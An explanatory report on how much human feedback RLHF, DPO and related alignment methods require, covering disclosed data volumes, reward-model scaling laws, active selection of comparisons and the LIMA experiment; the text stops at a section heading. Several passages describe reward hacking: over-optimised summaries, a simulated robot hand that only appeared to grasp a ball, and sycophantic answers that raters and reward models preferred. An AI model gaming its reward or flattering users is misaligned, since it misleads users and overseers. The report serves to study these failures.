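# How much human feedback alignment methods require

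## What is human feedback, and how much have developers collected?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). This pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape the model's behavior. Its best-known component is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. The usual aims are helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies have published about six families of models and found these aims in all of them.

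Human judgment is slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to use less of it or replace it with something cheaper. Whether they have succeeded depends on what counts as success. A model can answer ordinary requests in the style of a good assistant and still behave badly in situations unlike its training data, and an experiment may have tested only the style.

### From base model to assistant

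Many later pipelines follow the pattern of InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, called demonstrations, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. Contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. The reward model was a fine-tuned language model with its final layer replaced so that it output a single score instead of text.

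The last stage was reinforcement learning. The assistant generated a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The 31,144 training prompts in this stage had no human labels. RLHF saves human labor because a reward model, once trained, can score any number of new responses using only computation.

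The score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so the team also penalised the assistant for drifting away from the SFT model. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in some pretraining text, the training maximised

r(x, y) − β × log[ π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant now gives to that response, πSFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same people, shows why the penalty is needed. As they trained summarising models harder to get high reward scores, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until higher scores went to summaries that people liked less.

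Not every pipeline has all of these stages. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the work that preceded Anthropic's first Claude model, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) skipped fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations. They held that the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it and running reinforcement learning.

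### How comparisons become scores

A comparison records only that a person preferred one response to another, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that a person will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point more than B, the prediction is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%.

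To fit a reward model, developers use the formula to infer scores from people's recorded choices. The scores start out more or less arbitrary. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability that the current scores assign to the person's choice and takes its negative logarithm as the loss. When A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

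The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, so pairwise data cannot fix an absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. The lack of an absolute level matters for safety because, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, the chosen response need only be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. A label on two bad answers still teaches the reward model something, but it does not supply an example of a good answer.

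The model also assumes that a large enough gap makes the choice nearly certain, which overestimates how reliable people are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons, and built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random. People also disagree considerably about language. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

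### What direct preference optimization leaves out

Many newer pipelines train on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rests on a piece of algebra. The penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best possible assistant takes each response's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r shows that a response's reward equals

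β × log[ π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

where πref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. Two responses to the same prompt share the extra term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a prediction about human choices written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and developers can train the language model on the comparisons directly, with the same kind of loss they would have used for a reward model.

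DPO removes the reward model and, in its basic form, the reinforcement learning loop. Switching from PPO to DPO therefore simplifies a team's engineering, but the team still needs labeled comparisons. Not all teams that use DPO give up reward models. According to Chalkidis, Alibaba's Qwen 2 team first ran DPO on a dataset compiled beforehand, then used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the language model's new responses as new pairs.

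### The kinds of human input

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes seven classes of human feedback. In some of these, people critique a single behaviour (often just as good or bad), compare several behaviours, improve the system's output, or comment in natural language. Six kinds of input matter most for assistants, and InstructGPT used nearly all of them.

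- Demonstrations are prompts with a response for the model to imitate.
- Comparisons record which of two responses to a prompt is better. A ranking of several responses breaks down into many comparisons.
- Ratings score one response by itself. InstructGPT's labellers gave marks from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response gave harmful advice.
- Written principles state how the model should behave in general. They may guide human labellers, as OpenAI's labelling instructions did, or an AI model that does the labelling.
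- Grading criteria state what counts as success on a particular task: a reference answer to a mathematics problem, a test that a program has to pass, a checklist.
- Evaluation is human judgment of the finished model. It produces no training data, but developers rely on it to learn whether the training worked.

People also write the prompts. For InstructGPT, the contractors wrote some, and customers typed others into OpenAI's public test page.

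A method can drop one of these inputs and keep the rest. LIMA, a 2023 experiment with 1,000 demonstrations, used no comparisons. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, uses a model that follows written principles to make the comparisons about harmlessness. An automatic check can replace comparisons wherever a program can recognise success. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write entirely in lowercase and once without it, then labelling the lowercase answer as preferred. Someone has to choose lowercase as the criterion, but no one has to judge the pair. A claim that a method works "without human feedback" is hard to assess without knowing which input was dropped.

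Feedback collected within one project can also measure different things. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the team said these were what it really cared about. The same pool of people could still supply both sets of labels.

### What developers have disclosed

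The best-documented projects date from 2017 to 2023. Their totals are in different units, so the column that gives the unit matters as much as the total.

| Year | Project | What the number counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | Comparisons of two video clips, per task | 700 |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | Comparisons of two video clips, per game | 5,500 |
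| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | Comparisons of two summaries | 64,832 |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning | Training prompts with a demonstration | 12,725 |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, reward model | Training prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | 33,207 |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Pairs of responses within a dialogue | About 160,000, by Chalkidis's count |
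| 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | Comparisons for helpfulness and safety | About 1.4 million, as Chalkidis reports |

InstructGPT's reward-model figure counts prompts, while Anthropic's, which is about five times as large, counts pairs. Each InstructGPT prompt had four to nine ranked responses, which yield 6 to 36 pairs. Its 33,207 prompts therefore correspond to between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties, which would put InstructGPT ahead. However, the pairs are not independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. The demonstration count of 12,725 also overstates the number of separately written tasks, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team made multiple training items from it by sampling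 different sets of those examples.

Even careful readers can also confuse the units in which feedback is counted. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI collected preference data from labellers for about 10,000 prompts and from customers for 41,000, and wonders how customers could have compared responses without any guidelines. But the two figures are counts of prompts grouped by who wrote them, and the contracted labellers did the ranking. Both counts also include prompts held back for validation. Chalkidis also credits Stiennon and colleagues with a dataset of 179,000 binary comparisons, but their paper gives 64,832. The larger figure may include comparisons that they gathered for evaluation and released alongside the training data.

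In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, so one conversation could produce several pairs. Those working on helpfulness picked the better response, while those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which steered the conversation towards worse behaviour. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly and acknowledged that this arrangement was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then compared two responses, a format Meta chose to get a wider variety of prompts. A million of these comparisons cover many more prompts than a million pairs taken from long rankings.

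The labour needed for a single unit of feedback varies even more. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips one or two seconds long, and they typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that about 5,000 labels took five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours for their summaries, or roughly two minutes or more per comparison. Lambert describes a commercial contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones.

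### What outsiders can learn today

Developers have disclosed less about human feedback since those projects. Chalkidis, whose survey runs to September 2025, found detailed accounts only in early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 mentions additional labelled comparisons without giving a number. He found no totals for Google's Gemini and Gemma models, and the documents on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how the developers used human-collected data. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, and that they rely more on model-generated data. Meta had already said that most of Llama 3's post-training data came from models.

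Lambert writes in his chapter that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture on the same subject, he says "very few" do, and gives NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. In the chapter, he says only that these datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference, are the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. He also says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 are therefore a poor guide to how much any leading developer collects in 2026, which could be more or less.

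### Why the amount collected is not the amount required

The totals in the table are the amounts of feedback developers collected, which may differ from the amounts they needed. A developer collects what its budget and schedule allow, and the resulting model shows at most that this amount was enough for whatever the developer tested. Finding out how much was necessary requires setting a performance target, training with different amounts of feedback, and seeing which amounts fall short.

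Christiano and colleagues came close to doing this, because their tasks had a true score that they could hide from the agent and later use to measure its performance. They replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and supplied 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. On the simulated robots, 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score, and 1,400 did slightly better than it. Results varied much more across the Atari games. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or approach ordinary reinforcement learning, well below the 5,500 labels that people provided per game. In Qbert, an agent trained on 5,500 human labels never got past the first level. This may be because short clips of the game are confusing to judge, in which case more labels of the same kind might not have helped much.

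For language, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by only about 1.1 percentage points, or a little over three points across the whole range.

Totals also include labels that contributed little or nothing to the final model. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches in a contract, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions, and he thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased labels are probably never used in a final model. Comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers who keep improving a model keep buying new comparisons. Totals can also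 omit data that a developer used but didn't collect. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, as well as its own comparisons.

The total amount of feedback is also a poor guide to how much of it bears on safety. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers tag many of InstructGPT's prompts by content. Of the tagged prompts in the reward model's training set, 6.9% involved sensitive content and 0.4% contained an explicit safety constraint. If the 6.9% figure holds for the whole set, about 2,300 of its 33,207 prompts involved sensitive content.

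## What do more human comparisons buy, and does the training method matter?

Adding comparisons makes a reward model more accurate, which lets developers train an assistant further before higher scores stop meaning better answers. The returns diminish quickly, though, and extra comparisons don't correct mistakes that most raters share. The choice between DPO and PPO appears to matter less than the quality of the comparisons. When comparisons are collected and which responses people see could matter much more. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that changing both cut the number of labels they needed by a factor of ten, although the labels came from a model instead of people.

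### Why a small dataset limits how hard developers can train

A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons gives high scores to some bad answers, and training on those scores makes such answers more common. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse this way while their scores rose.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This would have required a very large number of human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised an assistant against a proxy. They treated the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer, so they could check at every point whether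 a higher proxy score reflected a real improvement.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, with no change to the assistant's parameters. To measure how far each method had moved the assistant from its starting behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio in the RLHF penalty. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R followed

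R(d) = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. Halving a reward model's β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions on values up to 60,000.

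More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but α and β did not change in a regular way as the dataset grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up. Four passes through a set of comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass through four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher one.

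The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not make up for missing data either. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### How quickly the returns diminish

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the rule for dataset size that Gao and colleagues could not find. They argue that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

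√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The argument treats training as a selection problem. Suppose that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, and that the comparisons are a developer's only information about which answers are good. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the developer can do no better than to pick the best of those. The best of a large number of draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number grows. The best of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. With σ for the standard deviation and p for the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the exact limit is

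gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If that is K, extra comparisons don't help because the developer is not training hard enough to use them. Training harder doesn't help when the comparisons are the limit, and it risks over-optimisation. Developers should therefore raise K in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues again used a large reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, for both the labels and the true ("gold") scores. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line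 in M.

On the fitted curve, going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 adds about 87% as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes ten times as many new labels. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well (99.0%), so the experiment is better evidence against faster growth than for this exact formula. Stiennon and colleagues' results with real raters also looked roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the data adding about the same amount to the reward model's accuracy.

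The design of Aouad and colleagues' study makes small datasets look worse than they need be. They always used 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered just two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. A developer with only 600 comparisons would spread them over far more than two prompts. The curve therefore reflects both the benefit of more comparisons and the benefit of more varied ones. They also selected or reweighted an existing model's answers rather than training an assistant, and they list tests with human preferences and actual training as future work.

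Variety does seem to matter. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from a mixture of preference comparisons and labels for whether answers to mathematics and coding problems were correct. More of this data made the reward models better at picking the best of several answers, and new prompts helped more than additional responses to the same prompts.

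The assistant improved much less than the reward model. In one of Hou and colleagues' experiments, PPO with a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. Assistants improved early in training, but more data then brought only marginal gains, even though the reward kept rising. Larger assistants also gained less from a reward model of fixed size, as Gao and colleagues had found. Hou and colleagues advise developers to collect as many comparisons as possible for the reward model, and to make them as varied as possible, but to use a moderate number of good prompts for reinforcement learning. Their five benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the small gain may be a poor measure of qualities that assistants learn more directly from human comparisons, such as tone or tact.

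Prompts for reinforcement learning are cheap because they need no human comparisons. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The weak point was the reward model, which extra prompts cannot correct. It compared each of the assistant's answers with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier answers for everything else. On about 90% of the new prompts, it rated the assistant's answer above the reference. When Shen and colleagues read the highly rated answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well because of superficial patterns in the text. They got better results by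 keeping only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores and by starting with mathematics and coding, where known solutions or tests can expose a wrong answer.

### Errors that more labels remove, and errors they do not

Raters make mistakes, and whether more labels help depends on whether those mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. A majority vote of five raters is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. Developers rarely buy 25 labels for one pair, but fitting one reward model to labels from many pairs has a similar effect, because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out.

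Suppose one answer is wrong but agrees with the user, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it over a correct answer. A majority of 25 raters will choose the wrong answer about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 will about 98% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unlimited labels of this kind scores the wrong answer 0.41 points higher than the correct one, since log(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. More labels only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

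Aouad and colleagues tested how much random labeling error matters in a large dataset. They repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's own ranking. The gains still followed nearly the same kind of curve, with a slightly looser fit. The test was mild in one respect, because the formula makes reversals most likely when two answers have similar scores, which is when a wrong label does the least harm.

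The best-known error that raters share is a preference for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They then looked for a cause in existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. When the researchers optimised answers against a reward model, truthfulness sometimes fell as sycophancy rose. A reward model can learn even a modest shared preference for sycophancy, and optimisation can then amplify it.

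Gao and colleagues recall an earlier case in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgments of video, learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Hiring more viewers would not have solved the problem, because everyone who watches from the same camera angle can make the same mistake. A second camera might have solved it. For sycophancy, the equivalent of a second camera is giving raters the time and reference material to check whether an answer is true.

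The scaling experiments with gold models cannot detect errors of this kind because they define the labeller's preferences as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their curves, like those of Aouad and colleagues, show how quickly a model learns its labeller's preferences, and the model learns any systematic mistakes in those preferences at the same rate.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied population, however many a developer collects. Rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A developer who pools comparisons from groups that disagree gets one compromise score and cannot tell from the data whether people were undecided or firmly divided.

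### DPO against PPO

DPO trains directly on human comparisons, while PPO trains on the scores of a reward model fitted to them. Two studies published in 2024 compared the methods and favoured PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues tested both on dialogue and on writing code in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, and a well-tuned PPO did better in every case.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the preference data, reward model and training prompts. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, advantages that Hou and colleagues describe as significant. Better preference data produced larger gains, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. AI models labelled some of the datasets, so better data here does not necessarily mean data with more human labels.

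The leading explanation for PPO's advantage is that PPO depends less on which responses the comparisons cover. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so if that set contains no really good answer to some type of question, DPO gets no direct signal that would make such an answer more likely. PPO has the assistant write new answers throughout training, and the reward model can give a high score to an answer better than any in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi set out a theorem that, to be sure of reaching the best possible assistant, methods like DPO need data covering the responses any assistant might give, whereas methods like PPO need data covering only the responses the best assistant would give. They conclude that PPO's advantage should appear mainly when the preference data lack variety. The theorem does not guarantee that the reward model scores unfamiliar answers correctly, and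 the ByteDance results show what can happen when it scores them wrongly.

DPO and similar methods, which do without a reward model, can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Limited data therefore also limits how far DPO training can usefully go.

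More recent evidence also favours keeping the reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried several ways of updating an assistant directly from a stream of new comparisons. The best did somewhat better than conventional RLHF on a fixed dataset, but clearly worse than their version that used a reward model. They designed that version and tuned it through trial and error, so the comparison is not independent.

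### Collecting comparisons while the model changes

"Online" can mean two things in this literature. PPO is online because the assistant keeps writing new answers during training, even if people made all their comparisons before training began. Data collection is online if people also compare the new answers, and only this changes what the developer asks people to do.

Fresh comparisons help because an assistant's answers change as it trains. A reward model that learned from the early answers becomes less reliable on the later ones. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on new data at regular intervals. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score rises by

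β × d × log k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add together. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once rounds become very short.

A developer who collects comparisons during training can choose which ones to ask for. Some provide very little information, such as those where the reward model already predicts with 99% confidence which answer people will prefer. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a plausible selection method can get stuck on uninformative comparisons. In their example, there are three possible answers, one good and two equally bad. The method samples the bad answers more often because it is uncertain how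 they compare with the good one, but then it mostly compares them with each other. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

Comparing every new answer with one from a fixed, weak model can also fail, because the new answer nearly always wins. Li and Yan propose comparing the current model's answer with one from the version just before it. Their guarantees apply to a simplified problem with a short list of possible answers and no prompts.

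In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) represent each pair of responses as a list of numbers taken from inside the language model. They track which regions past comparisons have covered and encourage the assistant to explore the rest. They report that this method used comparisons more efficiently than the alternatives they tested.

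### A tenfold saving, in simulation

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined online collection with a method for choosing informative pairs. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Their 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics and other common uses, and each prompt led to one comparison.

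The baseline was offline RLHF, in which the starting model wrote all the responses and a reward model learned from all the comparisons before reinforcement learning began. The new algorithm differs from it in four ways.

The incremental algorithm collects comparisons in batches of 64. After each batch it adjusts the reward model slightly, then the assistant, and the adjusted assistant writes the responses for the next batch. The algorithm also trains the assistant on another 64 prompts that need no labels, using only the reward model's scores. The team also tested periodic retraining, which starts again from the original models after every 400 batches. Retraining at short intervals takes a lot of compute because it repeats earlier work, which incremental updating avoids.

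For each response, the reward model estimates the probability p that a person would choose it over an alternative. The basic training signal is p − ½, so training makes the response more likely if p is above one half and less likely if it is below. With this signal alone, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the model limited the damage but gave worse final results. The team instead added a small positive constant ε, called the affirmative nudge, making the signal p − ½ + ε, and the collapse did not occur.

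The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so without the constant, training pushes one response down exactly as hard as it pushes the other up. Adding the constant makes training reinforce the assistant's existing responses more than it discourages them. This small change might help because pushing a response down does not determine what will replace it, and the replacement could be worse.

To let the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, the team attached 100 small networks to it, each of which produces its own score for a response. The networks all learn from the same comparisons, but they start from different random values, and each includes a random component that never changes. They tend to agree where the comparisons are enough to determine a score and to disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement indicates uncertainty. The networks increase the number of parameters by well under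 5%.

**Informative pairs.** For each prompt the assistant writes 16 responses, which form 120 different pairs. The algorithm uses 100 networks to estimate p for every pair and asks for a judgment on the pair whose estimates vary most. If all 100 networks put p at 50%, they agree that the choice is a coin toss, and a label would teach the model little. If half of them put p at 10% and the other half at 90%, a label shows which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

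With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Earlier attempts at active selection had reported needing two to five times fewer comparisons, according to Asghari and colleagues. They project that the algorithm's saving will grow with the dataset, so that 1 million comparisons would achieve what otherwise takes 1 billion.

### How far the result can be trusted

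A simulator made all the choices in this experiment in place of people. It scored the two responses with a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The win rate was the same simulator's average estimate of how often a person would prefer the trained assistant to the starting model.

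This is a reasonable way to compare the efficiency of two algorithms, since the same simulator supplied the preferences both had to learn and scored the results. But the simulator was easier to learn from than real raters, because its choices followed exactly the formula that the reward models assume and it applied one consistent standard. Real raters get tired, disagree about what makes a good answer, and share biases such as a preference for answers that agree with them. The labels in the experiment contained random error, which more data can average out, but any systematic error in the simulator counted as correct. A more efficient algorithm would also learn the simulator's faults more quickly, which would raise its win rate.

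The 1,000-fold figure has much weaker support than the tenfold one. The team fitted each algorithm's win rate w after n comparisons with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

and extended the curves beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts. The projection extends the new algorithm's curve to five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both algorithms will eventually win every comparison. As the curves flatten out near 100%, a small error in the estimate of b makes a very large difference to the number of labels at which one curve catches up with the other. If offline RLHF levels off at some lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would have no meaning.

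The tenfold saving also depends on the offline baseline. The team developed both algorithms, and their paper lacks the detail others would need to reproduce the results. The 1,000 prompts in the final evaluation came from the same internal collection as the training prompts, so the win rates measure performance on familiar kinds of request. They don't show how many comparisons an assistant needs to behave safely in situations unlike its training.

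Using the method with real people would also mean waiting after each batch, because the model can't write the next set of responses until the raters have answered. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 312 rounds. The commercial contract that Lambert describes delivered labels once a week for six weeks, and at that pace 312 rounds would take six years. A developer would need raters who respond within minutes or hours, or much larger batches, which would give up some of the advantage of updating the model continually.

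## Can a thousand good examples make an assistant?

The methods in the previous section all need thousands of comparisons, but LIMA, the 2023 experiment with 1,000 demonstrations, needed none. Researchers at Meta and three universities fine-tuned a strong base model, and people often liked its answers as much as those of commercial assistants. However, the test measured only how good the answers looked to raters, and LIMA handled malicious requests unreliably. In 2025, fine-tuning on equally small datasets produced large gains in mathematics, but the models had already gone through post-training, and the datasets relied heavily on answers that other AI models had written.

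### Where LIMA's examples came from

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. They started from LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model.

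Three-quarters of the demonstrations came from websites. The team took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote 200 more prompts and answers themselves, keeping to a uniform tone and often acknowledging the question before answering it. The last 50 examples came from an existing collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

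The team picked high-scoring questions on Stack Exchange and took the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. A filter then removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. A Stack Exchange score is upvotes minus downvotes. The 400 answers therefore had at least 4,000 net upvotes in total, which means forum readers had already done a good deal of judging for the team.

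### What the raters preferred

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of the researchers. For each prompt, crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another system's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations.

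"Equal or preferred" counts every tie in LIMA's favour. The same figures mean that raters preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time and DaVinci003's 35%. Raters are also likely to call a tie when they can't tell which answer is right, so prompts that are hard to judge would tend to raise LIMA's figure.

The win over DaVinci003 is weak evidence about RLHF, because the two systems had different base models and different demonstrations. To find out what RLHF adds, Zhou and colleagues would have had to train LIMA further on comparisons and test the result against the original, which they did not do. The Alpaca comparison is better controlled, since both models began as LLaMA 65B, but Alpaca's examples differed from LIMA's in quality as well as number. The result shows that 1,000 carefully made examples can beat 52,000 less carefully made ones, but it doesn't show that the number of examples is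 unimportant.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent. Most of these prompts resembled something in the training data, at least in format. LIMA did slightly worse on 20 prompts that did not, with four failures and nine excellent answers, but that sample is very small.

### Thirty dialogues

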